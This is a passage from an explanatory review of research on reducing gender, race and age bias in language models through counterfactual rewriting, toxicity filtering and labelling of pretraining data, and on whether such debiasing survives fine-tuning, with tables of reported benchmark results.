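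### FairBERTa and a trained rewriting model

Swapping gendered words using a word list also produces bad sentences. Tokpo and Calders found that one popular list turns a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The same list lacks "herself", so that word stays unchanged in a sentence where Anthony discovers programming "after teaching herself some Python".

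In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Rebecca Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to do the rewriting instead. Over five months, 524 crowd workers rewrote 98,583 short texts so that a person in each text had a different gender, race or age. About 70% of the changes were to gender, and nearly 15% each were to race and age. The researchers used this dataset, called PANDA, to fine-tune BART, a model that turns one text into another. The resulting model, which they call the perturber, takes a text, a word to change and a target such as "man", "non-binary" or "Asian", and where needed it changes the other words that refer to the same person.

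The perturber's output overlapped more with human rewrites than the output of two rule-based programs. It scored 86.7 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale up to 100, while the programs scored 80.6 and 72.3. One of the programs changed "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek" to "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek", while the perturber correctly wrote "his". But the perturber also changes Queen Victoria to a nonexistent King Victor.

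To prepare the pretraining text, the program splits it into snippets of 256 tokens and handles each snippet as follows:

1. It finds every word that refers to a demographic group.
2. It lists each of these words with every possible new target, leaving out the group that the word already refers to.
3. It picks one word and target at random, with equal probability for every combination.
4. It gives them to the perturber and replaces the original snippet with the result.

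If only gender is considered, "Sue called her son" has three such words with two possible targets each, making six combinations. Four of them change Sue, and two change her son. Anyone who isn't chosen stays the same, so a text about several people is only partly rewritten. The rewritten corpus has the same number of snippets as the original, which makes the method closer to CDS than to CDA.

Rebecca Qian and colleagues pretrained FairBERTa from scratch on the rewritten text, using the design of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. They trained one FairBERTa on 16 GB of books and Wikipedia and another on RoBERTa's full 160 GB corpus. For the smaller corpus, they trained their own RoBERTa with the same settings for comparison. For the larger one, they compared FairBERTa with the RoBERTa that other researchers had released, so differences in training could account for part of the result.

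HolisticBias puts descriptions of people into template sentences and reports the percentage of pairs of descriptions that a model treats significantly differently. The row for WEAT and its sentence version, SEAT, gives the percentage of tests that found a significant bias. Lower is better for both percentages, while a CrowS-Pairs score is better the closer it is to 50.

| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB (released) | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
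|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, HolisticBias | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| Gender, CrowS-Pairs | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Race, HolisticBias | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Race, CrowS-Pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| Age, HolisticBias | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Age, CrowS-Pairs | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| WEAT and SEAT | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |

Gender bias fell on both tests and at both corpus sizes, although the improvement on HolisticBias shrank from 45% with the small corpus to 12% with the large one. Results for race and age were mixed. With 160 GB of text, FairBERTa did worse than RoBERTa on age in HolisticBias and on race in CrowS-Pairs.

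Rewriting made the CrowS-Pairs score for age much worse at 16 GB and slightly better at 160 GB. Rebecca Qian and her co-authors suggest that age is difficult because writers express it in so many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago". Chance is another plausible explanation, because Yahia and colleagues' scores for physical appearance varied widely between random seeds. There is only one FairBERTa at each size, so we can't tell the two explanations apart.

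The rewriting did not reduce general ability. The table gives the median score over five rounds of fine-tuning for six of the language-understanding tasks in the GLUE collection.

| GLUE task | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB (released) | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable grammar (CoLA) | 59.81 | 62.81 | 61.36 | 61.57 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 93.92 | 92.66 | 93.50 | 94.61 |
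| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 89.87 | 88.37 | 90.90 | 90.40 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 91.17 | 91.22 | 91.77 | 91.42 |
| Logical entailment (RTE) | 72.92 | 72.75 | 75.50 | 76.90 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 91.89 | 92.13 | 92.70 | 92.99 |
| Average | 83.26 | 83.32 | 84.29 | 84.65 |

Gains in accuracy on some tasks roughly cancel losses on others, so a developer who can afford the rewriting loses little or no accuracy overall, at least on tasks like these.

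### Changing pronouns late in pretraining

FairBERTa's training text had gender, race, age and some names changed together, so its results don't show which change mattered. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of pronouns. Pythia is a set of 16 next-word models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Its developers released the checkpoints and the exact order of the training data, so researchers can rerun the end of pretraining with a single change.

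Biderman and colleagues repeated the last part of pretraining for four models, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights. They started from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens (7%) before the end and used the same text in the same order, but replaced the masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-weight model, they also did this for the last 63 billion tokens (21%).

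WinoBias was adapted for next-word models by turning it into multiple-choice questions and counting how often a model preferred the stereotyped pronoun. This happened less often after the change to pretraining at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. The gender bias score on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which were initially more biased. The models became only slightly worse at predicting text.

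The treatment replaced "he" with "she" but never the reverse, so the models may simply have learned to prefer "she". If the questions were split evenly between jobs stereotyped as male and as female, always choosing "she" would score 50%. The largest model went past 50% and favored anti-stereotyped answers, much as BERT over-corrected when Webster and colleagues trained it only on swapped sentences. A general preference for "she" would not fully explain that result, but favoring anti-stereotyped answers is still a bias.

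*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a more targeted version of the experiment on a newer family of models. Midway through pretraining, the gender of pronouns was swapped only in documents that mention stereotyped professions. The gap between pro- and anti-stereotyped sentences narrowed at both model sizes tested, for professions stereotyped as male and as female. The billion-weight model had more bias overall than the other, and its bias fell further.

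These experiments complicate Yahia and colleagues' finding that bias forms early. Stereotypes may appear in the first 7% of pretraining, but different text in the last 7% can still weaken or even reverse them. A developer may therefore not need to start from scratch, but later training on ordinary text could also bring the stereotypes back.

### Small models trained from scratch

Using much less text reduces the compute needed for full pretraining. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, limits models to about 100 million words of training text, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard and read. Trhlik and colleagues used a small masked model from the challenge that takes just over 30 GPU-hours to train, so they could train several versions from scratch, including the controls that Webster and colleagues lacked.

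They averaged the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores into one measure of bias and three tests of grammar and world knowledge into one measure of ability. More able models tended to score as more biased, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine BabyLM models and 0.75 across 16 standard models. A treatment could therefore lower a bias score just by making the model worse. The same concern applies to the BERT model with raised dropout, which became less accurate as well as less biased.

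In the original text, male words were twice as common as female ones (2.07% against 1.03% of all words). Trhlik and colleagues applied two-sided CDA, which made the corpus 59% longer. As a control, they duplicated the same number of randomly chosen sentences without swapping any words. They compared all models after the same number of training steps, which meant about 12.6 passes through each of the longer corpora and 20 through the original.

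The CDA model learned more slowly at first but ended with close to the original model's ability. Its bias stopped growing, while the original's kept rising. The control model lost about as much ability as the CDA model but was only slightly less biased than the original. Most of the benefit therefore came from the swapped words, not from the repetition or the slower learning. Four CDA runs with different random seeds gave very similar results.

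Trhlik and colleagues also rewrote the corpus with FairBERTa's perturber, limited to gender and race. It changed 84.9% of the 128-token chunks, nearly always for gender, and made people non-binary about as often as men or women. The resulting model was less biased than the CDA model and slightly more capable than the original. This agrees with the FairBERTa results on gender, using about one 800th of the computation. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the perturber did better than CDA because it covers more groups and produces more varied sentences. Removing toxic sentences in further runs also reduced bias.

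It is less certain that these results apply to larger models. To test this, Trhlik and colleagues applied a range of debiasing methods to existing copies of BERT and of the small model, and compared how bias and ability changed in each. The changes had a correlation of 0.98. That figure overstates the agreement, because their method, canonical correlation, finds the combination of the two measures that agrees best, and they compared only a handful of interventions. All of those interventions also changed finished models, so the test provides little evidence about pretraining itself.

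The small models have learned too little for the researchers to test them on realistic tasks. They are also trained to fill in masked words, while most chatbots predict the next word. Trhlik and colleagues recommend that developers use the small models to find promising methods, then test those methods on full-size models.

### Counterfactual text written by language models

Trhlik and colleagues point out that few researchers address bias before or during pretraining. Most recent work applies counterfactual text, increasingly written by language models, to models that have finished pretraining. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) call their method Context-CDA in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*. They argue that plain swapping produces text unlike anything in the original training data, and that fine-tuning on it damages a model's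 language ability.

Context-CDA first swaps gendered words in a corpus of news commentary in the usual way. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is much larger than most of the models being debiased, then rewrites each swapped sentence with more context. To filter out text that would confuse the smaller model, the program samples several rewordings of each sentence, groups those with the same meaning and calculates how widely the probability is spread over the groups. A wide spread means that the meaning is uncertain, and the program removes the 30% of sentences with the highest uncertainty. The smaller model then trains on the rest.

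| StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs | BERT, untreated | BERT, CDA | BERT, Context-CDA | GPT-2, untreated | GPT-2, CDA | GPT-2, Context-CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype score (50 is best) | 59.95 | 58.55 | 57.75 | 63.17 | 57.34 | 56.13 |
| Language score (higher is better) | 79.87 | 68.41 | 78.67 | 77.46 | 69.61 | 75.25 |
| Combined score (higher is better) | 63.96 | 56.71 | 66.48 | 57.04 | 59.39 | 66.01 |
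| CrowS-Pairs (50 is best) | 58.01 | 54.96 | 53.43 | 51.52 | 50.01 | 50.76 |

Plain CDA lowered BERT's language ability score by more than 11 points and reduced stereotypes only slightly, so its combined score ended up below the untreated model's. Context-CDA recovered nearly all of the lost ability, but substantial bias remained. BERT's stereotype score needed to move 10 points to reach 50, which would indicate no preference for stereotypes, but it moved only 2.2.

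Parihar and colleagues also tested three other models and report similar patterns. With BERT, after further training on tasks, Context-CDA did better than plain CDA on sentence similarity and about as well on Bias in Bios, so Context-CDA's more natural text mainly protects language ability.

Better-written counterfactuals could also help in pretraining, where a model reads far more of them, but Parihar and colleagues did not try that. Having Llama rewrite every gendered sentence in a pretraining corpus would be expensive, and Llama could introduce stereotypes of its own. Trhlik and colleagues suspected this had happened when they had a larger Llama model rewrite toxic sentences and bias fell surprisingly little.

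## What happens when biased or toxic text is removed before pretraining?

Deleting toxic text avoids the cost and risks of having a language model rewrite it. But it also removes mentions of the people the text was about, which rewriting keeps. Deletion therefore changes who appears in the training text as well as what the text says about them.

Most of the research concerns toxic text, which is insulting, threatening, obscene or hateful. Stereotypes are often none of these. Common filters don't target polite sentences like "The nurse said she would be late", even when many such sentences together link nursing to women.

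### How filters choose what to remove

The simplest filter uses a blocklist and deletes any document that contains a word on the list. The best-known example is the filter for C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which was built from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The filter's blocklist originally kept rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It includes slurs and also "sex", so the filter deletes a long medical article that uses that word even once.

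A classifier instead gives each document a toxicity score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developer deletes everything above a chosen threshold. Many researchers use Jigsaw's Perspective API, a scoring service trained on people's ratings of online comments. A threshold of 0.9 removes only documents rated as almost certainly toxic, and lowering it to 0.3 also removes many whose toxicity is uncertain.

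Developers also use classifiers that keep text resembling Wikipedia or other trusted sources, but these classifiers are poor at excluding toxic text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found that a Wikipedia-based classifier kept about nine in ten of the sentences that toxicity filters had flagged. They also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now disclose less about their filters than a few years ago. Outsiders therefore know most about older corpora such as C4.

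### What filters removed from web text

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed less than 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. Long documents have more chances to contain a listed word, and the deleted documents were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed.

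The list removed a lot of text it was not meant to catch. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

The losses also differed by dialect. Dodge and colleagues used a program to estimate each document's dialect from its words, and found that the blocklist had deleted 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The program had learned the dialects from tweets, so it may misjudge some web pages, but such errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference. African American English made up 0.07% of the documents in the finished corpus, but it was already very rare before the blocklist, at about 0.11% when calculated from these figures.

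Blocklist filtering was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than those that mentioned gender, race or religion. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of the removed documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be harmless. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The researchers advise against blocklists and warn that a model trained on the remaining text will work less well on text by and about minorities.

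Stranisci and Hardmeier compared several filters on web pages from August 2024. They counted mentions of people listed in the database Wikidata and grouped them by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
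|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

Women generally lost more mentions than men, but the effect on the whole corpus was small. Even the C4 blocklist would reduce women's share of mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%, so most of the imbalance existed before filtering. The loss was concentrated in one kind of text, since the filters removed "pornographic actor" more often than any other occupation among Western women. Removing such pages makes women slightly rarer in the corpus, but it may also make the corpus's portrayal of them less sexualised.

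People would often keep text that filters flag. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. One flagged sentence described how audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sex. The researchers chose many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them, so 88.5% isn't an error rate for the whole corpus.

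The same audit reports that, among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, the C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Because sentences that no filter flagged are left out, these percentages don't show how much of all the text about transgender people a filter would delete.

### What happens to toxicity and ability

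Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how filtering affects the finished model. They pretrained 28 next-word models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on differently filtered versions of C4 and another corpus. They built their unfiltered C4 without the blocklist. They tested how often each model wrote toxic text, how well it identified toxic text after fine-tuning, and how well it answered questions. The table gives changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

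| Filter applied to C4 | Data kept | Toxic text written | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Blocklist | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |
| Inverse (least toxic text deleted) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

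Stricter filtering made the models less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity. The loss was largest on hate speech that people had written to fool a classifier, where the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 at the strictest threshold. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. A company that wants a model to moderate comments may therefore prefer the inverse filter, which gave the best scores for recognising toxicity.

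The blocklist reduced toxic writing about as much as a threshold of 0.7 did, but it deleted 21% of the data instead of 14%.

The reductions may look larger than they are, because Perspective API both selected the text to delete and scored the models' writing. A model can improve its score by avoiding words that the classifier rates as toxic, whether or not people would find them offensive. Small changes are also hard to interpret, because in separate experiments, deleting the lowest-quality text raised toxic writing by 7% to 11%, and deleting the highest-quality text raised it by about 10%. The halving at the strictest threshold is much larger than these changes.

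Deleting any text may also do more harm as models grow. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough compute, large models did best with no filter at all, even on text full of junk. But they studied general text quality, so their result doesn't show how unfiltered models would treat different groups.

### Whether filtering toxic text reduces stereotypes

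One of Longpre and colleagues' measures comes closer to social bias. When they gave the models prompts about gender, race and religion, the share of toxic continuations fell from 3.9% to 1.2% at the strictest filtering threshold. But this measure counts only toxic text, so a model that always continued "The woman worked as a" with "nurse" would get a perfect score.

C4 provides evidence that models can still learn prejudice from a filtered corpus. Dodge and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a model trained on C4, with questions such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. It tended to associate Jewish people with good qualities and Arab people with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs containing "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The blocklist had already removed pages containing any listed word, so this difference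 came from the pages that remained.

The gap of 7.5 percentage points shrank to 4.5 in *New York Times* articles and vanished in Al Jazeera articles. A developer might therefore reduce this bias by choosing sources carefully, although Dodge and colleagues expect that reducing many biases at once this way would be very hard. They didn't retrain a model to check whether the text caused the bias.

Trhlik and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether toxic text causes stereotypes by retraining a small model without it. They deleted every sentence that a classifier labelled toxic or hateful, about 3.4% of the corpus. The model's combined bias score on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs fell clearly, and its ability fell slightly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced ability as much but bias less, so the improvement didn't come simply from having less text.

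The result may not fully carry over to other corpora. The small models' training text was more than three times as toxic as a reconstruction of BERT's, so there was more to gain from cleaning it. Trhlik and colleagues also repeated only their CDA runs with different random seeds, so the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain.

### The argument for keeping some toxic text

Longpre and colleagues' results on identifying toxic text suggest that a model needs such text in its pretraining data to recognise it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that including it also makes a model easier to correct later.

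Their argument starts from the way a network stores information. It has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so some features have to share directions in its internal vector space. If $v_i$ is the direction for feature *i*, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A feature's entanglement is 0 if its direction is separate from all the others and 1 if it coincides with another. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated features, and suppressing it would then damage those features too. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, Li and colleagues found that a rare feature became less entangled as they added more examples of it.

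They then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open next-word model. Every version saw the same amount of C4, and they added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the text. They trained each mixture twice. Afterwards they tried several ways of making the models less toxic:

- **Prompting** tells the model to be respectful.
- **Steering** shifts the model's internal vectors away from toxicity as it writes.
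- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains it on example answers.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimization) trains it to favour the better of two answers.

The table shows Perspective API toxicity scores (0 to 100) on prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
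|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
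| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the C4 model.

Part of the 4chan model's advantage comes with reduced language ability. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model did similar damage, with losses of 2.85 and 2.88. At that level, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). Weak steering and DPO provide stronger evidence of an advantage, because with them the 4chan model was clearly less toxic on both tests at almost the same loss.

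The experiment by Li and colleagues is too narrow to give the "definitive answer" they claim on whether to filter toxic text. The 4chan models saw more text in total, and the main comparison has no control with the same amount of harmless forum posts. The experiment also added toxic text to C4, an unusually clean corpus, which is different from leaving a raw web crawl unfiltered. And if a developer releases the model's weights before treating it to reduce toxicity, users get the more toxic version.

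The experiment measured only toxicity. ToxiGen's toxic prompts target 13 demographic groups, so a lower score suggests less abuse of those groups, but not that the model has stopped associating engineers with men. The argument also depends on toxicity being rare in clean text. Gender stereotypes are common in ordinary writing, so the training data already contains plenty of examples, and the argument doesn't justify adding more.

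### Labelling toxic text instead of deleting it

Labelling keeps toxic documents in the corpus but marks them, so that the model learns to tell them apart. Li and colleagues tested two methods that Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed in 2023. INST begins each document with a sentence stating whether it is toxic, and MEDA adds the document's toxicity score. The developer later prompts the model with the label for harmless text. On ToxiGen, INST lowered toxicity from the C4 model's 41.40 to 18.99, and MEDA lowered it to 22.02. On RealToxicityPrompts, INST lowered it only from 31.15 to 30.09, and MEDA only to 28.32.

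When a classifier mistakes harmless text for toxic text, labeling it does less harm than deleting it, because the text, such as an article about same-sex marriage, stays in the corpus. But if the classifier labels many such articles toxic, the model could learn to avoid the subject when asked for harmless text.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labelling with other changes to the pretraining text of a model with 1.7 billion weights. They scored documents from 0 (safe) to 5. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and further training on maths problems, they measured how often the model complied with harmful requests.

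| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of less safe documents | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus texts explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus labels on unsafe text, used during writing | 8.4% |

Deletion alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think this was because it had never learned how to respond to harmful material, which agrees with Li and colleagues' argument. But Maini and colleagues propose a different remedy, adding explanations and warnings instead of raw abuse.

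Maini and colleagues labeled unsafe documents by inserting a special marker at random points, amounting to 5% of the documents' length. When the model wrote, a program compared several continuations at once and dropped the half most likely to be followed by the marker. About 8% of harmful requests succeeded when the marker was in the pretraining text, compared with about 30% when it was introduced only during instruction tuning.

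This test is even less related to stereotypes than toxicity scores are, because many of the requests concern topics such as hacking or fraud. A model could refuse to write a racist insult and still let applicants' names affect how it ranks them for a job.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found evidence against the idea that a model must see unwanted text to be corrected later. They removed medical material from the pretraining text and could still train the model to behave as intended on medical topics. They also found that removing individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. A filter for toxic text could therefore cut a slur and keep the rest of the article, which would avoid much of the loss that Dodge and colleagues found in C4. But Rathi and Radford tested only medical knowledge, and there are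 no obvious tokens to remove when a stereotype is spread across millions of polite sentences.

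## Does debiasing done in pretraining last through fine-tuning?

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model before they use it, so a reduction in bias could fade, or the model could relearn the bias from the new data.

The bias transfer hypothesis, named in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022), is the claim that stereotypes learned in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. If the claim is right, correcting one widely used model would protect every system that developers build from it. If the harm comes mainly from the fine-tuning data, debiased pretraining would achieve little, and each developer would have to deal with the problem separately.

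So far the answer seems to depend on the task. Altered pretraining has had a lasting effect on tests of sentence similarity, but almost none on occupation classification.

### Fine-tuning models with altered pretraining

Webster and colleagues measured gender bias in BERT Large at intervals while fine-tuning it on STS-B, a dataset for rating how similar two sentences are. They compared the public model with their CDA and dropout versions. The bias score is again the correlation between the model's gender associations and the share of women in each occupation.

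At the start of fine-tuning, all three models did poorly at the task and had low bias scores. As accuracy rose, bias generally rose with it. The public model still ended up the most biased and the CDA model the least, with a correlation close to zero. Webster and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings gender bias back, but that altered pretraining makes a model more resistant to it.

The CDA result varied a lot between fine-tuning runs, so some runs probably ended with a mild stereotype and others with a mild reversal. The test also suits CDA because its sentences use "man" and "woman", the kind of words that CDA swaps in the pretraining text.

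A developer can limit what fine-tuning changes by freezing some layers, which keeps their weights fixed. Webster and colleagues froze increasing numbers of BERT's 24 layers, up to all but the last. The CDA model stayed the least biased of the three and as accurate as the public model, however many layers they froze. The dropout model lost accuracy when most layers were frozen, which suggests the extra dropout had removed useful information along with the bias. Freezing 16 layers was a reasonable compromise for that model because it reduced bias and kept accuracy good.

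The same study's coreference results don't test whether debiasing lasts through fine-tuning, because Webster and colleagues froze the whole pretrained model and trained only a small network on top of it. The lower Winogender scores therefore measure bias in the original pretrained vectors. They did fine-tune the model for Bias in Bios, where neither CDA nor dropout reduced the bias.

Rebecca Qian and colleagues ran a broader test on FairBERTa, the model they had pretrained on rewritten text. Their measure, the fairscore, is the share of a classifier's answers that change when the perturber (their rewriting model) changes the gender, race or age of someone in the input:

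$$F_S = \frac{|\{x \in X : f(x) \neq f(\tilde{x})\}|}{|X|}$$

Here *f* is the fine-tuned classifier, *X* is the set of test texts that mention a demographic group, and $\tilde{x}$ is the rewritten version of text *x*. If a classifier rates "Sue's restaurant was to die for" as positive but gives a different label when "Sue" is replaced with "Yitong", that text counts towards the fairscore. A lower fairscore is therefore better.

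They fine-tuned each model twice, once on the ordinary task data and once on a version rewritten by the perturber. The table gives fairscores as percentages. The single-task rows are for the models pretrained on 160 GB of text.

| Task | RoBERTa, ordinary data | FairBERTa, ordinary data | RoBERTa, rewritten data | FairBERTa, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable grammar (CoLA) | 6.93 | 5.88 | 3.78 | 4.41 |
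| Sentiment (SST-2) | 2.55 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 7.60 | 5.56 | 3.22 | 2.86 |
| Logical entailment (RTE) | 4.03 | 3.23 | 6.45 | 6.45 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 2.17 | 2.17 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| Average, 160 GB | 4.66 | 3.57 | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| Average, 16 GB | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.39 |

At 160 GB, FairBERTa's average after ordinary fine-tuning was 23% lower than RoBERTa's, so some of the benefit of rewriting the pretraining text lasted. Rewriting only the fine-tuning data worked better, lowering RoBERTa's average by 31%, and required rewriting much less text. With rewritten fine-tuning data, the two models' averages were nearly equal, at 3.19 and 3.23. At 16 GB, however, FairBERTa's advantage over RoBERTa was larger with rewritten fine-tuning data than with ordinary data, so it isn't clear that rewriting the fine-tuning data makes debiased pretraining redundant.

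Some of these differences come from very few answers. Judging from the percentages, there were about 248 test texts for RTE and 196 for SST-2, so FairBERTa's lead after ordinary fine-tuning at 160 GB was only two answers on RTE and three on SST-2. The difference on duplicate questions is more reliable because that test set is much larger.

The fairscore also favours FairBERTa, since the same perturber rewrote both its pretraining text and the test texts. A changed answer is also sometimes correct. For example, the perturber once produced the phrase "A 'Asian Austin Powers?'", which a classifier that judges grammar should mark as ungrammatical.

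### Removing bias in an earlier round of fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a pretrained RoBERTa model twice. They first trained it on one labelled dataset with a penalty for bias, then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the model on a second dataset without any penalty. Although the debiasing took place after pretraining, the experiment still tests whether ordinary fine-tuning undoes an earlier correction.

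One of the biases they studied is the tendency of hate speech detectors to flag harmless sentences like "I am a Muslim". For this they minimised

$$\ell_c + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap W} \phi(w, x)^2$$

where $\ell_c$ is the ordinary classification loss, *W* is a list of 25 group names and $\phi(w, x)$ is how much the model's prediction changes when the program removes word *w* from text *x*. The constant α sets the weight of the penalty. If deleting "Muslim" makes the sentence look much less hateful to the model, φ is large and so is the penalty.

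For gender, they used adversarial training, in which a second classifier is trained to predict the person's gender from the model's internal vectors while the model is trained to prevent this. They tried both methods on bias against African American English, which toxicity detectors flag too often.

The table compares four ways of training the final model. The hate speech score adds up how far the false positive rate for each group name differs from the overall rate. These rates come from 77,000 template sentences. For occupations, Jin and colleagues split Bias in Bios in half and used one half in each round. The other rows use different datasets in the two rounds.

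| Final task and measure | No first round | First round without correction | First round with correction | Correction in the final task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab, false positive gap (lower is better) | 20.01 | 14.00 | 12.23 | 4.20 |
| Hate speech on Stormfront, false positive gap (lower is better) | 11.51 | 8.26 | 6.86 | 3.80 |
| Toxic tweets, accuracy on harmless African American English (higher is better) | 78.77 | 78.98 | 81.24 | 77.53 |
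| Coreference, WinoBias gap (lower is better) | 8.04 | 10.54 | 9.27 | – |
| Occupations, true positive gap (lower is better) | 13.83 | 12.59 | 11.99 | 9.61 |

The correction carries over to the second task, but for hate speech and occupations it helped much less than correcting the final task directly. For toxic tweets, correcting the first round helped but correcting the final task didn't.

An extra round of training can reduce bias even without any correction, by giving the model more examples. On Gab, a social network, an uncorrected first round accounted for 6.0 points of the 7.8-point improvement. The correction added the other 1.8 points, less than the corrected model's standard deviation of 3.3. The correction had a clearer effect when each round used half of the Gab data, reducing the gap from 17.67 to 10.02.

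For coreference, training first on biographies made the bias worse, and the correction only partly reversed this. For occupations, correcting the first round lowered the gap by just 0.6 points compared with leaving it uncorrected, and the gap had a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. Even when the second round used the same kind of biographies as the first, almost none of the correction lasted.

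Jin and colleagues also tried to remove several biases in a single first round of training. Training on Gab posts and tweets reduced bias against both group names and African American English in later tasks. Replacing the Gab posts with posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, gave little or no benefit for hate speech detection on Gab. When they added gender as a third bias, one version produced a useless coreference system in five of six runs.

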